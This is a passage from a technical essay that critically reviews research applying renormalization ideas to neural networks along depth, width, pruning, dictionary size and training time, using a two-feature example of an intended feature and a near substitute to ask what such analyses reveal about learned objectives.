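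where χ is the growth factor for differences in size. The first term passes on the variation from earlier layers, and the second adds the variation that the new layer creates. V starts at zero. At the critical setting, χ is 1 for ReLU, so the contributions accumulate and V = 5(ℓ − 1)K². For tanh, χ is slightly below 1 and the kernel is shrinking, so V falls like 1/(6ℓ).

Judged by V alone, finite-width effects would be relevant for ReLU and irrelevant for tanh. But a variance means little without the size of the thing that varies, and the tanh kernel is itself falling like 1/ℓ. Dividing V/n by K² corrects for this, and does the job that a change of units does in physics. The normalized size is then about 5ℓ/n for ReLU and (2/3)ℓ/n for tanh, so both grow in proportion to depth over width. These are the values at a width of 1,000, from the leading formulas for deep networks, with the ReLU kernel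 set to 1:

| Activation | Layers | Kernel K | Vertex V | V/(nK²) | Typical variation in the kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 10 | 1 | 50 | 0.05 | 22% |
| ReLU | 100 | 1 | 500 | 0.5 | 71% |
| tanh | 10 | 0.05 | 0.017 | 0.0067 | 8% |
| tanh | 100 | 0.005 | 0.0017 | 0.067 | 26% |

The last column is the square root of the one before it. With 10 layers, a ReLU network of this width stays fairly close to the infinite-width description. With 100 layers, a single network can be far from the average, and the leading formula is only a rough guide. A 100-layer network would need a width of 10,000 to have the same depth-to-width ratio as the 10-layer one.

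Roberts and Yaida conclude that finite-width effects are always relevant, in the sense that they grow along the flow. Whether they are relevant in the stricter sense of having a positive scaling exponent depends on what counts as one step. If depth is treated as length, going from 10 layers to 100 coarsens the description by a factor of 10, and the normalized vertex grows by the same factor, so its exponent is 1. But in Mehta and Schwab's stack, every layer coarsens by a fixed factor, so depth is the logarithm of length. The vertex then grows logarithmically with length, which is slower than any positive power, and physicists would normally call such a coupling marginal. The calculation is the same either way, but only the first reading gives an exponent to compare with those of other couplings.

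### Depth as a position

Grosvenor and Jefferson (2021), in *The edge of chaos*, treat depth as a continuous variable. They start from an equation for how a network's state changes over time, which covers both recurrent networks (those that feed their output back into themselves) and ordinary layered ones. From this equation they derive a field theory, which in physics describes a system with a variable at every point in space and time. Here, position along the network's depth replaces space and time.

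In this theory, correlations decay with separation in depth, much as they decay with distance along the Ising chain. The correlation length sets how many layers a signal can cross before it is lost, and it diverges at the boundary between order and chaos. Corrections for finite width again come in powers of depth over width. Grosvenor and Jefferson wanted to know whether these corrections move the boundary, because its location in experiments differs somewhat from the infinite-width prediction. They found that the corrections change the correlation length but apparently don't move the boundary. They advise scepticism about this result because their approximation breaks down at the boundary.

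They assumed that the statistics are the same at every layer far from the input and output, which gave them formulas they could solve. Under this assumption, there is no flow from layer to layer. Depth is then a position, and the network's total depth limits how far a correlation can extend. To renormalize such a system, one would merge neighbouring layers, as decimation merges neighbouring spins, instead of counting each layer as a renormalization step. The ratio of depth to width is used both when depth is treated as a position and when it is treated as a scale, so finding the ratio in a calculation does not establish that depth is a scale.

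### Which direction is coarser

Researchers who hope to use renormalization for AI safety also disagree about which end of a network is coarse. Some say it must be the output, because a classifier reduces an image to a label, and discarding irrelevant detail lets it handle new images. Others reply that one can equally describe the layers as refining features. Edges combine into the texture of fur, and textures combine into ears and tails, so each layer has more structure than the one before, and the deeper layers could be the finer ones.

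Counting units doesn't settle whether a layer coarse-grains its input, since a hidden layer can have more units than the layer below it. Information theory partly answers the question because, as Lin and colleagues explain, no function of an input can carry more information about something than the input does. The last layer can't contain any information about a cat in an image that was absent from the pixels. But later layers can make the information in the pixels easier to read. Separating cats from dogs may take a very complicated function of the pixels but only a weighted sum of the last layer's activations.

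Depth seems best described as coarsening if we measure total information, and as potentially refining if we measure what a simple probe can recover. Safety researchers mostly work with probes, so the second measure is the practical one. With that measure, though, a feature could become easier to read up to a middle layer and harder afterwards, in which case depth would have no single coarse direction for that feature.

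### Layer-by-layer measurements after training

The layer statistics above describe untrained networks. Haggi-Mani and Rish (2026), in *Rank Collapse, Fixed Points, and the Renormalization Group Structure*, looked for coarse-graining in trained ones. They criticize earlier accounts of transformers, the architecture behind language models, for describing a renormalization flow through the layers without measuring one. Their own network is simpler than a transformer, with six blocks and no attention, the mechanism transformers use to move information between positions in a text. They trained it to fill in masked symbols in random sequences where each symbol depends only on the one before.

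Their main measure is the effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in a layer's activations. Before training, it fell only from 16.0 to 15.2 between the input and the last layer. After training on sequences whose correlations last about one symbol, it fell from 14.4 to 1.7. After training on sequences with a memory of about seven symbols, it did not fall. They interpret this as the network keeping the variables that matter for prediction and discarding the rest, as renormalization would.

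The set-up makes this hard to believe. Without attention, the network processes each position separately, and every masked position receives the same input, a row of zeros. Haggi-Mani and Rish acknowledge that the network can do no better than guess from the overall symbol frequencies, so the rank cannot reflect any use of context. The training loss also counts only the masked positions, while the rank comes from sequences with no masking, so training never rewarded the network for keeping or discarding anything in the measured activations. The collapse may be a side effect of learning the symbol frequencies, which are nearly uniform in one case and very uneven in the other.

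Two of their observations are useful anyway. Most of the change between layers occurred at one or two places. If this is common, treating every layer as an equal step would be a mistake. The result also depended on how they averaged. When they averaged the activations over each sequence before computing the rank, the long-memory network appeared to compress 6.5-fold. The sequences themselves fell into a few clusters, and averaging made this clustering look like compression by the network.

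One proposal is to disturb the activations at one layer and measure how fast the disturbance grows or decays through the later layers. This would give something like a scaling exponent for each direction in activation space, which effective rank cannot provide.

### What survives to the last layer

Depth is a problematic scale axis for studying learned objectives because it ranks properties of inputs inside one fixed network. Whatever drives the output has to reach the last layer. In the two-feature example, a network that follows the intended feature carries x1 to the last layer and a network that follows the substitute carries x2, so an analyst who examined either one would find that the feature it uses is relevant along depth. Because the two features nearly coincide on ordinary inputs, even the last layers of the two networks might look much the same there. They would differ on inputs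 where the features conflict, but anyone who has such inputs can look at the outputs instead.

For the Ising chain, a physicist chooses the coarse-graining rule and then finds out which couplings grow. In a trained network, the weights are the rule, and the objective is part of those weights. A network with the wrong goal coarse-grains its inputs differently from one with the right goal, and each preserves what its own goal requires. Calling the objective relevant along depth is then close to a tautology, and it doesn't help predict what the network would pursue in a new situation.

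Comparing networks of different total depth avoids the circularity, and Roberts and Yaida's recursions can be read as making this comparison. One could train networks with 10, 20 and 40 layers on the same data and measure how each behaves when the features conflict. But each network would learn its own weights, so total depth would be a control parameter, and a trend in the results would not be evidence for or against coarse-graining.

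The experiment that Haggi-Mani and Rish propose could be more informative if the analyst chose the disturbance with the two goals in mind. Suppose a network computes 0.75x1 + 0.25x2. On an ordinary input, the analyst nudges the early activations to raise x1 by a small amount δ and lower x2 by the same amount. The output changes by 0.5δ, and the factor 0.5 is L₋, the observable for the learned objective. The analyst can therefore measure L₋ without an input on which the features conflict outright. Following the nudge from layer to layer would also show where the network starts to favour one feature over the other.

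This works only if the analyst already knows which direction separates the two goals. It also assumes that the response to a small change predicts the response to a complete conflict. That is true of a weighted sum, but a nonlinear network could rely on one feature when the two features nearly agree and on the other when they clearly disagree.

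## Width: removing neurons or expanding around infinitely wide networks

Some researchers who apply renormalization to width keep every unit and use the width to set the strength of interactions in a physics-style theory of the network. Others remove units or weights and study the network that remains. Removal is closer to decimating a spin chain, with the smaller network as the coarser one.

### Width as the strength of interactions

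*Neural Networks and Quantum Field Theory* (Halverson, Maiti and Stoner, 2020) starts from the Gaussian limit of very wide random networks. In physics, a Gaussian distribution over functions describes a free field, whose particles do not interact. A network of finite width departs slightly from the Gaussian, and these departures correspond to interactions.

To measure an interaction of order r, one averages the product of the network's outputs on r inputs and subtracts whatever the lower-order averages already account for. For a Gaussian, nothing is left above second order. For a network of width N, the remainder is proportional to 1/N^(r/2−1). The output is a sum of N terms, one per hidden unit, and each term contains a random weight of typical size 1/√N. The subtraction cancels every product except those whose r factors all come from the same unit. There are N of these, each of size N^(−r/2),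 which gives the formula. Halverson and colleagues derived it for r = 4 and r = 6 and conjectured it for higher orders. Leaving out constants that depend on the inputs and the activation function, the sizes are:

| Width N | Fourth order (1/N) | Sixth order (1/N²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 |

They checked this on ten million random networks at each of several widths between 2 and 1,000. The fourth-order term fell as expected until sampling noise hid it. The sixth-order term did the same for two of the three activation functions but could not be distinguished from noise for the third. In deep networks, the ratio of depth to width sets the size of these corrections.

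The powers of N look like scaling exponents of −1 and −2, and one coarse-graining procedure produces them. It treats each hidden unit's contribution to the output as a microscopic variable and replaces each pair of contributions with their sum divided by √2. Each step halves the fourth-order cumulant and quarters the sixth-order one, and the Gaussian is the fixed point. In this scheme, wider networks are coarser. The argument requires the units to be independent, as they are before training, so it doesn't apply to anything they have learned together.

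Halverson and colleagues' own flow keeps N fixed. Their corrections involve integrals that can be infinite when taken over all possible inputs, so they restrict the inputs to lie between −Λ and Λ. For images, Λ would limit how bright or dark a pixel can be. Predictions for ordinary inputs should not depend on this limit, so the couplings have to change with it. In their formulas for a ReLU network with a single input variable, the fourth-order coupling falls as Λ^−5 and the sixth-order one as Λ^−7. Both are irrelevant as Λ grows, but Halverson and colleagues keep the fourth-order coupling because without it the theory would describe only infinitely wide networks.

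Erbin, Lahoche and Ousmane Samary (2021), in *Non-perturbative renormalization for the neural network-QFT correspondence*, replace this limit on the range of inputs with a limit on their resolution, so that blurrier data count as coarser. In another version, they hold the resolution fixed and vary the standard deviation of the network's weights, so networks of equal width but different weight standard deviations lie on the same flow. Neither version removes any neurons, and the networks are untrained. In both theories, width is a control parameter, as Greenspan and colleagues treat it.

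### The two-feature example at different widths

For the networks that Halverson and colleagues studied, the average kernel is exactly the same at every width. The same is true in the two-feature example for a network with one hidden layer of N linear units, fixed random input weights and trained output weights. Averaged over the random draws, its kernel is x1x1′ + x2x2′ for any N, so the eigenvalues of the average kernel are 1.98 for the sum of the features and 0.02 for their difference at every width.

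Separately drawn networks vary less as width increases. A single network's smaller eigenvalue typically differs from 0.02 by about 14% at a width of 100 and by about 1.4% at 10,000. These deviations are tiny compared with the 99-fold gap between the two eigenvalues, so widening the network does little to raise L₋, the learned fraction of the difference between the intended feature and the substitute.

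### Whether learned features survive

The calculation assumed that training leaves the kernel fixed. Whether it does in a wide network depends on the parameterization, the rule for how the initial weights and the learning rate (the size of each training step) change with width. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, classified a large family of these rules. Some make the outputs grow without bound as the width increases, and others prevent training from changing the network's function. They proved that every other rule leads to either a limit in which features change during training or regression with a fixed kernel, but not both.

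The standard rule sizes the initial weights so that activations stay about the same size from layer to layer, and it uses one learning rate throughout. In one step, each of the n output weights changes in proportion to its unit's activation. These changes add up instead of cancelling, so the output changes by about n times the learning rate. To keep the output finite, the learning rate must shrink like 1/n. At that rate, activations in hidden layers after the first change by only about 1/√n, so features change a tenth as much at a width of 10,000 as at 100. Yang and Hu's alternative, the maximal update parameterization (μP), adjusts the scaling of each layer so that every layer changes as much as it can without diverging.

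Experiments with Word2Vec, which represents words as vectors and puts similar words close together, showed the difference between the fixed-kernel limit and μP. In the fixed-kernel limit, the vectors for American cities and states were still essentially random after training. Under μP, the cities separated from the states, and the separation became clearer as the width grew.

If greater width counts as coarser, the contribution of learned features is irrelevant under the standard rule, with an exponent of −1/2, and marginal under μP. A very wide network under the standard rule can still have an objective, but when x1 and x2 conflict, the architecture's initial kernel determines how the network weighs them, and training can no longer build new features.

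Most developers use the standard rule, and their networks learn features even though this limit predicts they won't. Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, found that the best learning rates often shrink only about as fast as 1/√n. They trace this to the loss function. With squared error, an oversized output produces an even larger correction at the next step, and training diverges. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, converts the outputs to probabilities, which stay between 0 and 1 however large the outputs become. Training then stays stable with a learning rate that scales as 1/√n, which is large enough for the hidden layers to keep learning.

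| Rule and loss | Learning rate | Change in later hidden layers | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, squared error | 1/n | Shrinks like 1/√n | Stable |
| Standard, cross-entropy | 1/√n | Independent of width | Grow like √n |
| μP | Independent of width | Independent of width | Stable |

*Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) attributes the effect instead to practical networks having finite width and taking larger steps than the infinite-width theory allows. Haas and colleagues tested two finite-width explanations and found neither sufficient. Their own account seems stronger because it also predicts when the effect should disappear, and in their experiments it did disappear under squared error. An exponent for learned features therefore means little unless the loss function and learning rate are reported with it.

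### Whether different widths learn the same function

If networks of any width can learn features, a narrow network might learn much the same function as a wide one. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* by training networks of many widths under μP and comparing their losses, their predictions on individual test inputs and their internal kernels. On CIFAR-5m, which has five million small images, networks only 128 channels wide behaved almost like much wider ones for a full pass through the data. Networks needed a width of about 512 to do so on ImageNet photographs, and about 4,000 on the Wikitext-103 collection of articles.

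On the two harder tasks the agreement did not last, and narrower networks fell behind sooner. Part of the gap came from random variation between networks with different starting weights. Averaging the outputs of many networks removes this variation, but averages of narrow networks still did worse than a single wide one. Vyas and colleagues call the remainder the "bias of narrower width". It matters more for objectives than the random variation does, because it shifts all the narrow networks in the same direction.

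Agreement on ordinary test inputs constrains the objective only if it is very close. In the two-feature example, if two models' values of L₋ differ by 1, their predictions during training typically differ by only 0.1, where the target's typical size is 1. Agreement to within 10% would leave L₋ uncertain by 1, which is too imprecise to distinguish a model that follows the intended feature from one that ignores the difference between the two features entirely. To fix L₋ to within 0.1, the predictions would have to agree to within 1%.

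Later theoretical work helps explain why μP makes widths comparable. *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026) treats a layer as a collection of neurons, each with its own list of weights. Under μP, a wider network draws more neurons from the same probability distribution, whereas networks of different widths under the standard rule are far apart even before training, by the paper's distance measure. Describing a network by its distribution of neurons also avoids the problem that hidden units have no fixed order.

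Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove a stronger result for an idealized form of learning. They draw networks at random and weight them by how well they fit the target, instead of training one network step by step, and use a scaling that allows features to change. Inputs are lists of d values, each +1 or −1. If the infinitely wide version reaches a good fit, and networks that fit that well are not too rare among the random draws, then a network whose width is polynomial in d reproduces the infinitely wide version's output on every input at once, to within a chosen error δ.

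The construction closely resembles coarse-graining. Vaintrob and Hänni keep a sample of the neurons and split what these compute into a few "active" directions, which depend strongly on the data, and many "lazy" ones. They preserve the active part, replace the lazy part with fresh random noise, and prove that the output hardly changes. This is separation of scales in the sense that safety researchers want, because they bound the effect of perturbing the discarded detail. The bound holds for every input, including inputs on which two goals conflict.

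Vaintrob and Hänni do not claim that ordinary training finds these solutions or that the required widths are practical. The proof shows only that a suitable narrow network exists, so a narrow network trained from scratch could still learn a different objective.

As Vaintrob and Hänni note, earlier work proved that a learner with a fixed kernel needs an impractical number of examples to learn parity, which is whether an even or odd number of the inputs are −1. A small network can compute parity easily. An objective that depended on a rule like this could survive under their scaling, but a learner with a fixed kernel would be practically unable to learn it.

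### Pruning as a renormalization step

Removing weights from a trained network is a more literal form of coarse-graining, with the sparser network as the coarser one. *Universality of Winning Tickets* (Redman, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studies iterative magnitude pruning, which trains a network, deletes the smallest weights, retrains the rest and repeats. The method can find "winning tickets", small subnetworks that train as well as the full network, and some tickets found on one task also work on another. The paper compares this transfer between tasks to how different magnets share large-scale behaviour.

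In their mapping, unit activations take the place of spins and weights take the place of couplings. Following every weight would be hopeless, so they track M_i, the share of all remaining weight magnitude that lies in block i of the network. If M_i is multiplied by roughly the same factor in each round, that factor gives a scaling exponent σ_i. A block whose share grows counts as relevant. They computed exponents for ResNet-50, an image classifier with four blocks, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which sort small images into 10 and 100 classes:

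| Starting weights and task | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.07 | −0.68 |
| Random, CIFAR-100 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| Pretrained, CIFAR-10 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.02 | −0.10 |
| Pretrained, CIFAR-100 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.10 | −0.16 |

In every row, the first three blocks are relevant and the last is irrelevant. Earlier experiments showed that tickets transfer between the two tasks, so the matching signs fit the theory. But each row comes from a single experiment, and the last block's exponent ranges from −0.05 to −0.68.

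The definition also has a problem, because the M_i are shares of one total, so if some grow, others must shrink. A block can be "relevant" simply because pruning removes its weights more slowly than the rest, whether or not the network's behaviour depends on it. For BERT, a language model with 12 layers, almost all the exponents lay between −0.010 and 0.018 on ten tasks, and Redman and colleagues suggest that the model is near a fixed point. A simpler reading is that pruning thinned most layers at about the same rate. The masks recording which weights to delete also came from the same pretrained model for all ten tasks, which probably accounts for much of the agreement between tasks.

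The conditions in their proof that pruning is a renormalization scheme are also weak. The rule that maps old activations to new ones must have non-negative weights that sum to one and must respect the system's symmetry. With the random choices fixed, almost any deterministic edit that keeps the network's form would meet these conditions. Retraining has to preserve the influence of the deleted weights, as summing over removed spins does in the Ising chain, but it preserves only what lowers the training loss. In the two-feature example, a pruned network could lose the whole difference between the features and its loss would rise by only 0.01.

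We could learn little about objectives even from reliable exponents of this kind. They are nearly the same for BERT models trained to judge sentiment and those trained to answer questions, so we can hardly use them to distinguish two goals that agree on almost all of the training data.

### Coarse and fine dictionaries

A researcher can also keep the network fixed and vary the width of its description, for instance by shrinking a sparse autoencoder's dictionary of features to get a coarser description. Ordinary sparse autoencoders are poorly suited to moving between levels, however, because each dictionary size needs its own training run and larger dictionaries can damage the general features. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that responded to female names and words like "she". In a larger dictionary,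 a separate feature for "Lily" appeared and the general one stopped responding to that name.

The Matryoshka autoencoder nests smaller dictionaries of features inside larger ones. For the language model Gemma-2-2B, it was trained to reconstruct the activations as well as possible from the first 2,048 features alone, from the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. This pushes general features into the small dictionaries and lets later features specialise. In a test using the first letters of words, specialised features took over cases from the general ones at a rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a standard autoencoder. Reconstruction was slightly worse, with 70% of the variance explained instead of 72%.

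Greenspan and colleagues count an autoencoder's size as a control parameter too. That seems right when each size is trained separately. In a Matryoshka autoencoder, though, the small dictionary is part of the large one, so dropping the later features is a coarse-graining step. The result still isn't unique because, according to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the same features may not reappear in another training run or at another level of sparsity.

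One of Bussmann and colleagues' tests resembles a conflict between an intended feature and a substitute. They trained classifiers to recognise professions from biased data in which, for example, nurses were always women. They then deleted the autoencoder features that carried gender, which improved the recognition of professions considerably more with the Matryoshka version than with the alternatives. The test used the full dictionary, so it shows that the method separates profession from gender well, but not whether a coarse dictionary would already contain both.

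A coarse dictionary probably would not separate two goals that nearly coincide. If a network's activations copied x1 and x2, and the dictionary had room for one feature, the best choice would be their sum, which carries 99% of the variance. Representing their difference as well would require a larger dictionary.

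## Training time: which features are learned first

A network usually learns the sum of the two features before their difference, which makes training time a natural candidate for the scale axis. Early in training, the network reflects only the strongest patterns in the data, so it is a coarser description than the fully trained network. Training therefore looks like renormalization run backwards, and coarse-graining means going back to an earlier stage of training.

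### The order of learning with a fixed kernel

We can derive the order exactly for lazy learning, in which the kernel stays fixed. Write the network's function as a sum of kernel modes. Let c be its coefficient on one mode and c* the target's coefficient on that mode. With squared error and very small training steps, the modes do not affect one another, and each follows

dc/dt = η(c* − c),

where η is the mode's eigenvalue and the unit of time absorbs the learning rate. The gap closes at a rate proportional to its size. If the network starts at c = 0, the fraction it has learned by time t is

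L(t) = 1 − exp(−ηt).

By training time t, the network has learned most of any mode whose eigenvalue is well above 1/t and almost nothing of modes well below it. So 1/t is a cutoff that moves down the spectrum as training continues. The formula for learning from P examples, Pη/(Pη + κ), gives the same order of modes, but the unlearned part of each mode shrinks like 1/P instead of exponentially.

In the two-feature example, the eigenvalues are 1.98 for the sum and 0.02 for the difference:

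| Time | Learned fraction of the sum, L₊ | Learned fraction of the difference, L₋ | Weight on the substitute x2 | Mean squared error in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.002 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.028 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.0067 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.0002 |

The error starts at 1 and falls by more than 99% by time 10. Yet on inputs where the features conflict, the model predicts only 0.18x1. Stopping training at that point leaves it unclear which of the two goals the model would pursue, because it has learned what they share but little of what distinguishes them.

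An undecided objective also keeps most of its starting value. If earlier training had rewarded the substitute, the model might start at L₋ = −1 and still be at −0.64 at time 10, when its training error would be only 0.027.

### Learning in stages

With a fixed kernel, all modes start to move at once. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) solves a case in deep linear networks where the modes move one after another. These networks have several layers of weights but no nonlinear activation function, so they can compute only weighted sums of their inputs. Their training is still nonlinear because the layers' weights are multiplied together.

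Saxe and colleagues split the correlations between inputs and outputs into modes, each of which links one input pattern to one output pattern. The strength of the link is the mode's singular value, s. In a network with one hidden layer, the mode passes through a weight a and then a weight b, and training has to bring their product u = ab up to s. When a and b are equal,

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u),

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. The factor s − u is the remaining gap, as before. The extra factor u slows the start: the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so while both are tiny, neither changes much. From a starting value u₀, the solution is

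u(t) = s / [1 + (s/u₀ − 1) exp(−2st/τ)].

This is an S-shaped curve that starts flat, rises fast and then levels off. The time to learn a mode is proportional to τ/s, apart from a logarithmic factor that depends on the starting value.

For example, take two modes with s = 1 and s = 0.1, and let u₀ = 0.001 and τ = 1. The stronger mode goes from 10% to 90% learned between times 2.4 and 4.6, and the weaker one between times 12 and 34. When the stronger mode is 90% learned, the weaker one is 2.4% learned. With a fixed kernel and the same tenfold gap in eigenvalues, the weaker mode would be 21% learned at that point.

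Saxe and colleagues compared their formula with simulations on 32 input patterns, each paired with 1,000 output features generated by a branching tree. They found a good match for a linear network and a rough one for a tanh network, but warn that the tanh match probably depends on the problem. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) applies the same approach to how concepts form. It defines a category's coherence as its singular value and proves that networks learn a category faster when it is more coherent. Representations split step by step into finer categories in a deep network but not in a shallow one.

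The derivation assumes whitened inputs, which are transformed to be uncorrelated and have the same variance in every direction. Whitening is a common preprocessing step, but it would remove the order of learning in the two-feature example. The sum and the difference would have equal variance, and with only one output, the target would be a single mode containing both, so L₊ and L₋ would rise together.

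### Jumps between saddle points

The plateaus occur near saddle points of the loss, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. One saddle point is where all the weights are zero. A network that starts near it changes slowly at first, then learns the strongest mode, and slows down again near another saddle point, where it has learned only that mode. In Saxe and colleagues' linear networks, every point with zero gradient is either a saddle point or a global minimum, so training can't get permanently stuck in a worse local minimum.

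How far this picture holds depends on the size of the starting weights. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021) shows that wide networks with larger starting weights begin close to a global minimum and far from any saddle, while those with smaller ones begin close to a saddle. As the starting variance goes to zero, training provably moves from the saddle at the origin to another where every weight matrix has rank 1, so each matrix passes on a single pattern. The paper conjectures that later saddles have steadily higher rank, and its simulations support this. Lazy networks have no such preference for low rank. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), researchers have proved the staged pattern for linear networks and some two-layer nonlinear ones, but not for all of training in deeper networks.

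### Training as a flow between field theories

In *Bayesian RG Flow in Neural Network Field Theories*, Howard, Klinger and colleagues (2024) turn the similarity between training and reversed renormalization into a procedure. They describe a large collection of networks by the distribution of functions the networks compute, which physicists would call a statistical field theory. Before training, this distribution is broad and contains almost no information about the data. Training concentrates it on functions that fit the data, which moves the field theory from coarse to fine.

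To undo training, they compute the Fisher information of each parameter in the trained network and choose a cutoff. They keep the parameters above the cutoff and redraw the others at random from the starting distribution. Raising the cutoff erases more of the training, until none is left. The procedure is a form of Bayesian renormalization, which orders descriptions by how much data it takes to tell them apart.

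They tried it on an ensemble of networks with hidden layers of 10, 10 and about 2,000 units, trained on 200 examples of a polynomial in two variables. The average loss barely changed up to a critical cutoff, even though many parameters had returned to random values. Beyond that cutoff, the loss rose steeply.

Coarse-graining erases parameters in an order set by the Fisher information at the end of training. Howard and colleagues report that important and unimportant parameters usually become distinguishable only late in training, once the loss has settled. Coarse-graining therefore does not retrace training, and a coarse-grained network can differ a great deal from the same network at an early stage.

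The two-feature example also shows a practical weakness in Howard and colleagues' procedure. If the parameters are the weights w1 on x1 and w2 on x2, the Fisher information matrix has 1 in both diagonal entries and 0.98 off the diagonal. Its eigenvalues are 1.98 for the direction w1 + w2 and 0.02 for w1 − w2, which is L₋. A cutoff between the two eigenvalues would keep the sum and randomize the objective. But Howard and colleagues use only the diagonal entries, because finding the eigenvalues of a large network's matrix takes a lot of computation. Both diagonal entries are 1, so their procedure would keep both weights or erase both. They defend the shortcut for matrices with few off-diagonal entries, but a close substitute for the intended feature guarantees a large off-diagonal entry.

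Gong and Xia (2022), in *Interpreting Deep Learning by Establishing a Rigorous Corresponding Relationship with Renormalization Group*, argue for the opposite direction. They feed Ising chains to a network and define a coupling between its outputs. This coupling tends to zero during training, as K does when the chain is renormalized, and they conclude that training is equivalent to ordinary renormalization. However, their theorem assumes that the best value of every weight is zero. The trained network then outputs 1/2 for every input, so it has learned no task. They can also choose a function of time in the proof that brings the coupling to zero. Their result therefore gives little reason to think that training on a real task coarsens anything.

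### Grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training examples early, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then improves abruptly. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, explain the abruptness without using training time. They train with added noise until the distribution of weights stops changing, then examine how that final distribution depends on the number of examples, the noise or the width.

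Rubin and colleagues track the overlap between each neuron's weights and the pattern that matters for the task. At first the most probable overlap is zero. As the number of examples grows or the noise falls, a second value, far from zero, becomes equally probable, and some neurons jump to it while the rest stay near zero. This is a first-order transition, and Rubin and colleagues compare the neurons that have jumped with droplets in a condensing vapour. In their calculation for modular addition, the mixed phase, which contains both groups of neurons, lasts while the noise variance falls from about 0.227 to 0.175, and the error drops by 30% over that range.

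Their other task has a target with a linear part and a smaller cubic part. A learner with a fixed kernel would need about 500,000 examples to pick up the cubic part, but their networks began to learn it at 3,000. Rubin and colleagues attribute this to the linear part, which is easy to learn and turns the neurons toward the direction the cubic part also depends on. They have not proved that this changes how the required number of examples scales. If it does, we cannot use the eigenvalues at the start of training to predict when a network will learn a fine feature, because learning the coarse one changes them.

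The theory explains the sudden appearance of features better than it explains the delay. One of its approximations replaces sums over training examples with averages over all possible inputs, which removes the gap between training and test performance that defines grokking.

Chen and colleagues merge neighbouring units in a network for modular addition. They use training time only as a control parameter, with the epoch (one pass through the training data) corresponding to temperature. All 30 runs reached 99% test accuracy between epochs 170 and 182. Around epoch 145, where accuracy rose fastest, they fitted a map from the couplings before merging to the couplings after it. Exponents derived from this map agreed with direct measurements to within 1–10%.

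Two problems weaken that agreement. The map has two growth factors, 1.57 and −1.62. No real power of 2 is negative, so the second factor has a scaling exponent only if we ignore its sign. Critical exponents also normally describe continuous transitions, but Rubin and colleagues found a first-order transition in a similar network. Both findings could be true, because one concerns a training run and the other an equilibrium.

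### Grokked and steadily trained networks

If time were a good scale axis, we might expect sudden and gradual learning to reach the same end state. Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Grokking vs. Learning* by changing only a multiplier on the starting weights. They count a run as grokking if the delay between fitting the training set and doing well on the test set is longer than the time taken to fit the training set. Grokking began at a multiplier of about 3 for classifying Ising snapshots as ordered or disordered, and at about 0.4 for addition modulo 113.

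Grokking and steady training led to the same main features. In the Ising task, every neuron in the final layer tracked the energy of the snapshot. In modular addition, each neuron specialized in one frequency. The score for this specialization is about 0.5 when a neuron handles the sine and cosine of a single frequency. It averaged 0.43 in grokked networks and 0.53 in steadily trained ones.

This is only weak evidence that the route does not affect the objective. Magnetization is an obvious substitute for energy in the Ising task, but Manning-Coe and colleagues deliberately included ordered snapshots with low magnetization, which can be classified correctly only by energy. The training data therefore determined which of the two features the network would learn. A fairer test would use training data on which both features give nearly the same classifications.

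The networks did differ in how many weights they needed. In modular addition, steadily trained networks with smaller starting weights were easier to prune, while the multiplier made no difference among grokked ones. With ten times the weight decay (a penalty that shrinks weights during training), pruning could remove 95% of the weights with a 5% loss of accuracy. According to the abstract, this is 25 times the compressibility of the base model and five times the best achieved in grokking, but in the body of the paper the fivefold comparison is with the best result in the main experiments. The specialization score fell almost tenfold in these extreme cases, so "same features, different encodings" hardly applies. In the main experiments, the pruning advantage disappeared when the batch size rose from 64 to 200.

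During the long plateau in modular addition, neurons kept specializing although accuracy did not improve. In the Ising task's plateau, the features hardly changed, and the network moved in an almost straight line toward smaller weights. Features may or may not change while the loss is flat, so neither loss nor elapsed time reliably tracks how fine the description has become.

### The optimizer can change the order

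Plain gradient descent moves weights fastest along the strongest modes. Muon, an optimizer that some language model developers have adopted for its speed, adjusts each update to be about the same size in every direction. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) analysed a simplified version, spectral gradient descent, in deep linear networks. All modes grow at the same speed there, so the weak ones finish first because they have less growing to do. The time to learn a mode of strength s is proportional to √s under spectral gradient descent and to 1/s under plain gradient descent. A mode one hundredth as strong as another therefore takes about a tenth as long to learn with the spectral method, but about a hundred times as long with plain gradient descent.

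They also trained image classifiers on handwritten digits, adding to each image one bright pixel whose position indicated the label. In test images where digit and pixel disagreed, the network trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses random batches of examples, relied more on the digit. The network trained with Muon on the same data relied more on the pixel. Making the pixel brighter reversed this result, because the pixel became the dominant feature, which SGD favoured.

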